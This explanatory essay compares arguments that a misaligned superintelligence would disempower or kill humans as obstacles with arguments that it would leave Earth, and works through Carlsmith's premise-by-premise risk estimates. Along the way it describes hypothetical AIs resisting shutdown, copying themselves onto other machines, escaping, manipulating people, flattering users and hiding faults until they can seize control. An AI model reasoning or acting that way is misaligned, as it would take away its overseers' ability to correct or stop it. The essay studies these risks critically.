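# Why advanced AI might treat humans as obstacles, and whether it might outgrow us and leave instead

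## Two expectations about an AI that surpasses us

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about what would happen to people if machines surpassed them at almost every kind of thinking. Newcomers to the debate tend to ask why an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would harm them if it did not hate them. The two main answers lead to opposite expectations.

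The obstacle argument is that a capable AI with the wrong goals would kill people or strip them of power because they hinder those goals. People might try to switch the AI off, and they control land, energy and materials that it could use. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about advanced AI, summarized the argument in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect".

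The departure view is that a superior AI would lose interest in humans and leave Earth without harming them, since space offers far more room and energy. The idea is familiar from fiction, and some AI researchers share it.

Neither expectation assumes that the AI will hate humanity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger arises because human survival requires scarce resources, such as the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, for which AIs may have other uses. They treated the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate might, as science fiction. People who expect the AI to leave don't expect hatred either, because they think it will have no interest in humans at all.

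In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) treats the villain as one example of a wider mistake, assuming that minds have human motives when they may not. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Pulp magazine covers used to show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if an alien would share the artist's attraction to women. Resentment is an easy example to spot, but boredom and wanderlust are human motives too. Anyone who expects an AI to leave because Earth has grown dull has to explain where that motive would come from.

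### What the main terms mean

An agent is a system that chooses actions because they are likely to achieve some goal. A chess program that picks its moves to win is a simple example. Steve Omohundro (2009) used nearly this definition in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, and applied it whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, a distance runner's final goal is to finish a marathon, and buying new trainers is an instrumental goal. "Want" is shorthand here and doesn't imply feelings. Bostrom dislikes even the word "drive" for an AI's instrumental goals because it suggests an inner tug. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example,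 but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

Much of the debate also assumes that an AI's final goals would be stable and strong enough to govern everything else it does. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book of the same year, Bostrom assumes only that an AI *could* have such goals. That leaves open whether the systems companies build will have them.

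An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend and that people would reject on seeing their results. For example, an assistant meant to help its users is misaligned if it ends up pursuing their praise, so that it flatters a user in the middle of a psychotic episode. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some writers apply the word to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour. He adds that, on a loose reading, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. So we learn little about how dangerous an AI is from the word "misaligned" alone, and it matters more how far the AI's goals differ from the intended ones.

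A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including physics, military strategy, programming and negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans, for example by gaining control of armies, factories and electricity grids and then ignoring orders.

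Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. A healthy, well-fed population that could never again change the rules it lived under would be disempowered. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many writers would also count a future in which a small human population lives permanently in a reserve run by machines. Thorstad points out that the step from disempowerment to catastrophe can be disputed. Someone might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for instance because wiser and more numerous successors might replace us.

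### Four attitudes, and why they do not settle the outcome

An AI could have roughly four attitudes towards humans. It could be hostile, and want to harm them as an end in itself. It could be indifferent, and give no weight to what happens to them. It could have slight concern, and give their survival a very small weight. Or it could have strong concern, and weigh their welfare heavily against its other goals.

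What happens to people depends not only on the AI's attitude toward them but also on what it can do, what it needs, and what it would give up by sparing them, so hostility need not lead to death, nor concern to safety.

| Attitude | How people could lose their lives or their power | How people could come through |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | The AI has the means to attack | It lacks the means, or still needs people for something |
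| Indifference | People threaten its plans or hold resources that it can use | They pose no threat and have nothing worth the trouble of taking |
| Slight concern | Sparing people costs more than the small weight it gives them | Sparing people costs it next to nothing |
| Strong concern | It misjudges what is good for people, or takes away their choices to keep them safe | It understands what people want and respects it |

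The indifferent AI matters most here because both expectations usually start from it. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while doing so gets it more decimals, and an observer might well take it for a friend. If the situation changes and it expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it immediately turns on people, though its attitude toward them is the same as before.

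Indifference in this sense is also different from inattention. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare would still keep track of humans for as long as they affected its plans, much as a farmer keeps track of the weather. The departure view is most persuasive when "it would not care about us" is taken to mean "it would not bother with us", but the second claim needs its own support. So does the claim that it would kill us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the suggestion that a truly indifferent AI might let people live because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. He begins his reply by noting that the biosphere holds a great deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. An indifferent AI would therefore have something to gain from taking that energy, but this leaves open how much it would gain and whether it could get the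 same energy more easily elsewhere.

Slight concern is on the list because caring about people even a little could be enough for an AI to save them if doing so took few resources. In *Its Favorite Things*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it unlikely that AI would care about us even a small amount. Other researchers think some such concern is quite plausible, and much of the disagreement over human survival is about this question.

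### Intelligence and goals

A common objection is that a machine smart enough to overpower humanity would also see that it should not, or would at least notice that its goals were pointless and choose better ones. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who gave the thesis its usual statement, pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

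*Orthogonality*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a highly capable machine could pursue a goal as dull as making tiny titanium cubes. A competent person who desperately needed to sell such cubes to feed a family could work out how to make them quickly and cheaply. Realizing that cubes are dull would not make that person stop, because the family would still have to eat. A machine would need no additional skills to do the same work if its calculations about cubes steered its actions directly, with no family or wage involved. Reflection would not lead it to something more meaningful, because it would not choose its actions by how meaningful they are, and it might go back to making cubes even after acing a written ethics exam.

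Arbital's article *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that some possible agent pursues a goal such as making paperclips for its own sake. The strong version is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything. One way to test the strong version is to imagine that aliens pay a fortune for every paperclip, then compare a superintelligence that makes paperclips for the money with a machine that simply wants them. The strong version would be false if the machine that wants paperclips had to be less intelligent than the paid one, because only a less intelligent machine could fail to see how pointless paperclips are.

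Bostrom allows that a very simple system may be unable to hold very complex goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Perhaps there are moral facts, and any fully rational being that grasped them would act on them. A machine could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense while lacking whatever faculty that kind of grasp requires. Some philosophers would refuse to call such a machine intelligent, but that would not make it less powerful. The thesis does conflict with the view in moral philosophy that knowledge of what is right must motivate every mind that has it, and someone who holds that view has a principled reason to reject the thesis.

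The economist Bryan Caplan is sceptical about AI risk, but he agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". When Yudkowsky challenged him to say which premise of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) accepted that part of the orthogonality premise and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible and has no bearing on which are likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that any given way of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They believe that present methods favour strange and unintended preferences, but they present that as a separate claim. A reader could accept the thesis and still expect AIs that learn from human writing, under human supervision, to nearly always care about people. If almost any goal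 is possible, a superintelligence that values human welfare is possible too. But if the thesis is true, we can't count on a machine becoming kind just because it is intelligent enough.

### Where the obstacle argument came from

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. His wartime colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

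Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, in the passage that later writers quote most. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that the quotation usually stops before Good's condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also restores the paper's opening sentence, in which Good tied human survival to building such a machine early. Good both hoped for the machine and feared it, but he did not explain in either passage why a machine with a harmless purpose would do harm.

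In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that harmless goals are not enough to make a system harmless, and in the talk he illustrated this with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own standards it should resist being switched off. With more computers it could play more and better chess, so it should break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in the process. The general claim is that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. This claim is now called instrumental convergence, and it is among the most contested steps in the argument.

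In the same year, in a chapter for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote what has since become the argument's motto: the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". Omohundro had worked out what a machine would try to get, and Yudkowsky included human bodies among those things.

Bostrom then gave the argument its standard form. His 2012 paper presented orthogonality and instrumental convergence as two separate theses, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought them to a wide readership. Orthogonality implies that a superintelligence need not be wise, and instrumental convergence implies that even a machine with a trivial goal might interfere with people. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom gave two reasons a superintelligence might do so, and he was more confident of the second: "Human beings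 might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A superintelligence might become too strong for people to endanger and could still have a use for their atoms.

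## The view that AI would outgrow humans and leave

People who expect a superior AI to leave imagine it withdrawing into thought, emigrating to space or separating from us peacefully. Many of them start by answering Bostrom's remark about atoms, pointing out that Earth holds only a tiny share of the atoms that a spacefaring machine could reach. Novelists and film-makers have imagined machines that leave because they have better things to think about than us. Some recent writers care less about where the AI would go than about why it would bother to fight. An argument for one version of the departure view often doesn't support the others.

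### Withdrawal into thought

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem worked out the idea in *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and as a book in 1981. The book is presented as a supercomputer's lectures, with a foreword and afterword by invented commentators. The Pentagon builds Golem to help fight wars, but as it grows more intelligent, it finds the military's demands logically inconsistent and loses interest. For a while it limits its own growth so that it can still talk to people, and it spends much of that time explaining how badly evolution designed them. An earlier machine, Honest Annie, has already gone further, and *On Stanislaw Lem’s Imaginary Magnitude*, a 2025 review by Super Doomed Planet, calls it "uncommunicative" in contrast to the lecturing Golem. Golem eventually stops talking too, in what Lem.pl, the official site for Lem's work, calls an "inexplicable departure from the human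 world".

Lem deliberately avoided giving the machine human motives. The book's instructions for first-time visitors warn that Golem has no personality or character in any sense they would grasp intuitively, and that if it seems to, this is because of intentions people mostly can't make out. Lem said the one trait it shared with us was curiosity. This makes Golem more believable than a bored or disgusted machine would be, but it also makes the story weak evidence about real AIs. If people can't understand the machine's motives, they can't predict whether the next one would also go quiet, or what it would do to someone who tried to unplug it.

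In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his AI operating system, then learns that she is in more than 8,000 relationships at once, 641 of them love affairs. She eventually leaves him because she and the other operating systems are about to reach a stage where they no longer need to interact with matter. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Her* says the film leaves this escape from matter "totally unexamined". According to the entry, that is normal in written and filmed science fiction, where the escape is usually a "budget-driven deus ex machina", a way to remove the machines from the plot without paying to show where they went.

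The complaint also matters for real AI. As far as anyone knows, a mind that computes needs hardware, and hardware needs electricity and cooling. If Samantha still runs in a data centre, people can switch her off, so she has the same reason to worry about them as Omohundro's chess robot does. If she runs somewhere else, we would want to know where, and how she got there without using matter. The entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also suggests that the operating systems will probably keep watching their former users, perhaps invisibly, and describes *Her* as a film that "resigns us to not owning the future". On that reading, Theodore and his friends end up happier but disempowered.

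The futurist John Smart has suggested where such minds might go. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposed that every sufficiently advanced civilization turns towards "inner space". It computes at ever smaller and denser scales, using space, time, energy and matter more efficiently, until it arrives at something like a black hole. He thinks black holes may be ideal for computing, learning and harvesting energy. This might also help to explain the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old universe. Smart draws his reasoning from developmental biology. Identical twins differ in many small, unpredictable ways, but they go through the same stages and end up much alike, and he thinks civilizations do the same. He expects those that stay in ordinary space to be very rare "developmental failures".

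Smart's hypothesis is about whole civilizations, though, and his predictions fit badly with machines leaving while people stay. He expects a civilization's radar, radio and television signals to stop, without exception, as it makes the change. If humans kept broadcasting after their machines had left, that would count against his hypothesis. He also expects planets with signs of life to be much scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy, where the older civilizations have already gone. That would be unlikely if those civilizations had left the life on their planets intact.

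### Emigration to space

The best-known advocate of the view that AI would leave is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratories in Germany and Switzerland developed long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that much of the speech recognition and machine translation of the 2010s relied on. In September 2026, Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* that he was joining the Tokyo company as chief scientific adviser and would be involved in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.

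His argument depends on where the resources are. In June 2017 he told the opening session of the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva that AIs would realize most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere" but out in space, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*, 2017). In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay from the same year, he added that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots. He expects self-replicating robot factories to spread through the asteroid belt and then, within a few hundred thousand years, across the galaxy, with AIs travelling by radio from transmitters to receivers. His dates vary a little, though he always predicts expansion outward from Earth. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* has him predicting trillions of factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 but allowing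 a few million years for the galaxy, and Axios (2017) quotes a similar figure.

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interviewer asked Schmidhuber whether superintelligence might be a threat. He did not think we should be afraid, because "most beings are mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves". He expected superintelligent AIs to be mostly interested in one another, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs are in other frogs. He also argued that we don't set out to kill ants just because we are smarter than they are.

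In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he argued that the beings to fear are those who share your goals and have to fight you for them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. He expected AIs to be very curious about us at first, because they would want to understand life and their own origins, but later to emigrate and have very little to do with humans. When the interviewer asked whether we might go the way of the Neanderthals, he answered "No".

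In the same answer, however, he granted that humans have accidentally exterminated a great many species, including some we never knew about. This weakens his case more than he seems to think. People who cleared forests for fields wiped out beetles that lived there, even though they shared no goals with the beetles and took no interest in them. Schmidhuber gives good reasons to think that AIs would not hunt us down, but the obstacle argument doesn't depend on their doing so. If instrumental convergence holds, agents that share no final goals can still fight over resources.

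The AIs' curiosity is not much of a safeguard either, since Schmidhuber himself says it lasts only until they understand life. In *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI seeking simple explanations for what it observed could find plenty of them without any humans. They think he has considered only the options that would appeal to a human who liked simple explanations. Schmidhuber has sometimes sounded less reassuring. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about 2011, he was asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe us out, and his whole answer was "Low for the next few months."

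The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted much earlier that machines would move into space, mostly because of taxes. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, forecast that fully automated companies would pay for humanity's long and comfortable retirement. People would keep the vote and never extend it to robots. They would also require every company's controlling software to contain something like the whole of corporate law, so that it had no motive to cheat. High taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth would push the companies' research out into the solar system, where a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow from local material. Some of these outposts would lose their parent companies and, with no people or taxes nearby, redesign themselves until their built-in laws had little effect. Moravec calls these outposts "Exes", a name he also gives to humans who convert themselves into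 machines and must give up the right to live on Earth in return.

People on Moravec's Earth are safe because they have kept enough power to make the dangerous machines live elsewhere. He calls freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth", and suggests that the law-abiding companies might have to defend the planet against whatever develops further out. He expects many Exes to behave decently, because very long-lived beings that remember billions of acquaintances gain from a good reputation. But he expects Exes that fall behind their neighbours to be consumed for their materials and energy, and thinks this may be the usual fate of humans who stay on Earth too long before joining them.

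Željko Švedić's essay *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias* argues on engineering grounds that the cold, vacuum and constant sunlight of space suit machines better than conditions on Earth do. Moravec had made much the same point, describing the sunlit vacuum as good for electronics though deadly to living tissue. The argument has merit, since rain, rust, dust and night are a nuisance to machines, which have no use for air. But a computer in space can shed its waste heat only by radiating it, and cosmic rays damage chips. A bigger problem is that the launch pads, chip factories and power stations an AI would need to leave Earth are on Earth, and people run them. An AI might still come into conflict with us over Earth before it could leave, even if it much preferred space in the long run.

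IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that Musk had recast his old warning that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Musk now says that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still has concerns about safety. But an AI that spread to other stars would not have to leave Earth, just as people spread out of Africa without emptying it.

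### Peaceful separation

In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is autonomous, has goals incompatible with ours, knows that people could shut it down and regards them as a threat. He asks why extermination would follow, since the superintelligence would have a huge range of other strategies. It could negotiate with people, deter them, manipulate them, isolate itself from them, make itself indispensable, or arrange things so that the conflict disappeared. It could also go elsewhere in a solar system full of empty asteroids and moons. He sees no reason for it to "fight 8+ billion territorial primates over one inhabited rock".

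He also argues that some writers are inconsistent. They imagine an AI inventive enough to escape containment, seize infrastructure and defeat governments, yet assume it could find no way to get what it wants except at our expense. It might instead discover new physics that gave it somewhere else to go. The complaint is fair, because someone who predicts extinction has to show that killing people, or taking what they live on, would serve the AI better than the alternatives, and popular versions of the argument often skip that step.

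The same standard applies to Kornetzke, though. A list of things an AI could do does not tell us which of them it would do. An indifferent AI would pick whichever served its goals best. His appeal to the risk of fighting also cuts both ways. If humanity could put up a dangerous fight, it could probably also stop the AI from building the rockets and factories that it needs in order to leave. By the time the AI is strong enough to go where it likes, fighting us may not be much of a risk any more. (There may be a stage in between, at which slipping away is feasible and winning a war is not. That seems to be the best case for his view, and it would depend on details of technology that nobody knows.)

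Several items on his list are not really forms of separation, either, because an AI that manipulates people or makes itself impossible to control has disempowered them. Some of his other suggestions are reasons for an AI to stay. For example, he argues that a superintelligence obsessed with knowledge would not want to destroy the biosphere, which he compares to a library that took four billion years to write and exists in only one copy. That may be true, but such an AI might copy the information and then have no further need of the biosphere.

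### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the view out as a formal argument. If humans are to come through unharmed *because* the AI goes away, at least five things have to be true:

1. The AI can leave.
2. It wants to leave.
3. It harms no one before it leaves or while it is leaving.
4. It and its copies leave nothing behind that competes with us.
5. No later AI stays.

If one of these were false, people could still survive, but only because of something other than the AI's departure. The sources mostly discuss the AI's ability and desire to leave.

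| Source | What it argues for | What it assumes, leaves open or contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Golem XIV* and *Her* | Nothing, strictly speaking: they show AIs that can leave and want to | Assume that nobody gets hurt and that no other AI takes over |
| *The transcension hypothesis* | Advanced minds can and will leave, and very few stay | Leaves open what happens to anyone who does not go with them |
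| Schmidhuber | AIs can leave, will want to, and have no motive to exterminate us | Accepts that some AIs stay, at least for a time |
| Moravec | Robots can leave, and taxes and law give them reason to | Contradicts the idea that no AI stays: obedient robots keep running Earth's economy |
| Švedić | Space suits machines better than Earth does | Assumes that an AI that prefers space will give up Earth |
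| Kornetzke | A superintelligence might be able to leave, and would have alternatives to killing us | Leaves open what stays behind and what later AIs do |

The best reason to expect an AI to want space is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, but Earth has both too. An AI with small needs would have little reason to leave. If its needs were enormous, it would have every reason to go into space but no obvious reason to spare Earth. Schmidhuber writes in Scientific American that the robot factories "will transform the solar system", which includes Earth. Whether an AI would make an exception for Earth depends heavily on how much it would have to give up to do so.

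The problem is worse because software moves by copying itself, and the original stays where it is until somebody deletes it. This is true even of Schmidhuber's AIs that travel by radio, since a transmission creates a new copy at the receiver and leaves the original intact. To leave in the sense that would help us, an AI would also have to erase itself here and shut down whatever it had built. It would lose a working base and gain nothing beyond what it got by sending a copy to the asteroids, and nobody on the list offers a motive for doing so.

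Even if one advanced AI left, others might stay. If each AI had a 90 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them left would be about 35 per cent for ten AIs and about half of one per cent for fifty. Real AIs would not be independent in this way. If developers built them all alike, they might all leave together, and the chance of that would be much higher than under independence. But Schmidhuber expects an "incredibly diverse variety of AIs" with partly conflicting goals, and he says that some will remain fascinated with life. Developers who had just watched an expensive system disappear would also have good reason to build a replacement designed to stay.

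Only Smart argues that AIs that stay would be rare, and his argument is an analogy with growing organisms. Competition might well favour the AIs that stay. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expects that once somebody publishes a workable recipe, many users will give their AIs different goals, often at odds with those of humans, and that the available physical resources will help determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. If he is right, an AI that left for the asteroids without using Earth's resources would leave them to any AI that stayed.

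## The argument that misaligned AI would disempower humanity, premise by premise

Unlike the departure view, the obstacle argument has a careful formal version. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability.

The AIs he worries about need not be superintelligent. They have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also have to make and carry out plans, and to understand roughly what they would gain from having power over people. Call a system like this a powerful agent. Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

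1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build powerful agents that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the agents that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways, and will do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
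5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The second premise can be true even if nobody wants a dangerous AI. Carlsmith writes that if people will buy tables, and a firm can only make flammable ones, the firm has an incentive to make flammable tables even though its customers would prefer fireproof ones. Under the third premise, a safe agent may be possible, but a dangerous one would be much easier to build, and developers might deploy it anyway because it hid its faults or because it was so useful that they took the risk.

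A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a small fraction of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States by one estimate. The world could recover from that, and Carlsmith thinks such a disaster might well lead to product recalls, new laws and even global bans, much as nuclear accidents turned the US away from nuclear power. The fifth premise is that these corrections fail, which doesn't require the AI to want humans as raw material. They might fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if misaligned agents behave well until they no longer have to.

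### Multiplying the probabilities

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional: it assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For example, the 40 per cent he gives the fifth premise is the chance that AIs would disempower humanity if misaligned agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance that they will do so. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

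In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected estimates for the same premises from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table gives both sets of figures and the running product after each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
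|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful agents are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

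Carlsmith rounded his answer to 5 per cent, and said he would probably add a point or two for catastrophes that do not meet every premise, such as one from an agent built out of scientific curiosity. He did not put much trust in the number. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4.

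In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving a reason. If he had become certain of the first two premises and left the others alone, the product would have risen only to 9.9 per cent. So faster progress in AI would hardly explain the revision by itself, and he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises too.

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had. They mainly disagreed with him about what happens after people deploy misaligned agents, most sharply over the fifth premise, which they put at 5 per cent and he put at 40. They expected people to regain control even after a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view, because the arguments in their written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such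 long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He also regarded the sixth premise as mostly a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. Even without that premise, their estimates for disempowerment differ from his by a factor of ten.

### A shorter argument with a more confident conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in fewer steps. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Companies train AIs rather than design them part by part, so they cannot choose what the AIs end up wanting. Whatever a superintelligence wanted, keeping people alive and free would almost certainly not be the best way to get it, and humans would lose a conflict with it.

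They are confident because an outcome can be easy to predict even when the details are not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, an amateur can be quite sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. Their book includes a detailed story in which an AI escapes and wipes out humanity, which they offer as an illustration of one route among many. If a reader showed that one step would not work, they would reply that a superintelligence would find another way.

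Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is hard to compare directly with Carlsmith's 5 per cent because it assumes that somebody *has* built a superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on Carlsmith's first two premises or his 2070 deadline. If we take those premises as given, Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a risk of about 10 per cent, while Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain. Some of the remaining gap comes from the kind of AI they consider. Carlsmith's powerful agents may be much weaker than a superintelligence, and people would have a better chance of stopping them.

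Having many ways to take control makes Carlsmith's fifth premise more likely but not the third, because an AI that doesn't want power won't use any of them. The book's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that the AI's goals would be bad enough to make it want control, and a longer list of weapons won't persuade a reader who doubts that claim. The ice cube comparison doesn't add much support either. We can confidently predict that an ice cube will melt because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat and everyone has watched ice melt, but no one has observed a superintelligence.

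### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's suffer from what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. People struggle to imagine really believing the earlier premises, so they judge the later ones as if they still lived in today's world. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every premise an author adds lowers the final estimate. If Carlsmith had understated the probability of each of his first five premises by ten percentage points, the correct estimate would be about 12 per cent, more than twice his own.

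The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith had framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when it might be more natural to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, multiplying the probabilities lowers the estimated chance of safety instead of the chance of catastrophe. If reaching safety takes six successes in a row, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of reaching it is only about 12 per cent. Soares had made much the same criticism, arguing that it is survival, not catastrophe, that needs many things to go right.

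Carlsmith knew of the fallacy and answered it in advance. He wrote that stating an argument in one or two premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events really do depend on many conditions. He agreed that his estimate was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also checked the estimate by restating the argument with only three premises. He put the probability that powerful agents would be feasible at 65 per cent, that safe ones would be much harder to build at 35 per cent, and that a catastrophe would follow from that at 20 per cent. Multiplied together, these again give about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was not a very strong check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

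The superforecasters' estimates offer a better test of the fallacy. When they estimated the overall risk directly, they gave 1 per cent, about five times what their answers to the separate premises imply. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but it may not be the whole explanation. The product of a group's median answers generally differs from the median of its members' own products, especially if people who worry about one premise also tend to worry about the next.

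But the length of the chain can't explain most of the disagreement. Commenting on Carlsmith's report, Soares used almost the same three premises as the short version and gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. Carlsmith got 5 per cent from a chain of the same length. They differ because Soares thinks safe agents will almost certainly be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that deploying unsafe ones will almost certainly end in catastrophe.

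A detailed story can also bias readers in the other direction, by making an event feel likelier than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A reader who has just finished the extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could easily make the same mistake.

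Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own work. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He added that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. Splitting a story into premises is one of the better ways to correct for its vividness, because the author has to ask how likely each part is. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on the story. That is a good answer to doubts about the details of how an AI would win, but it doesn't cover their broader picture of what a superintelligence would be like, which could itself be persuasive mainly because it is easy to imagine.

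### The first two premises at the end of 2026

Carlsmith's remaining doubt about the first premise was whether anyone could build powerful agents by 2070. The evaluation group METR tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts looked much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills models need for AI research were still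 improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

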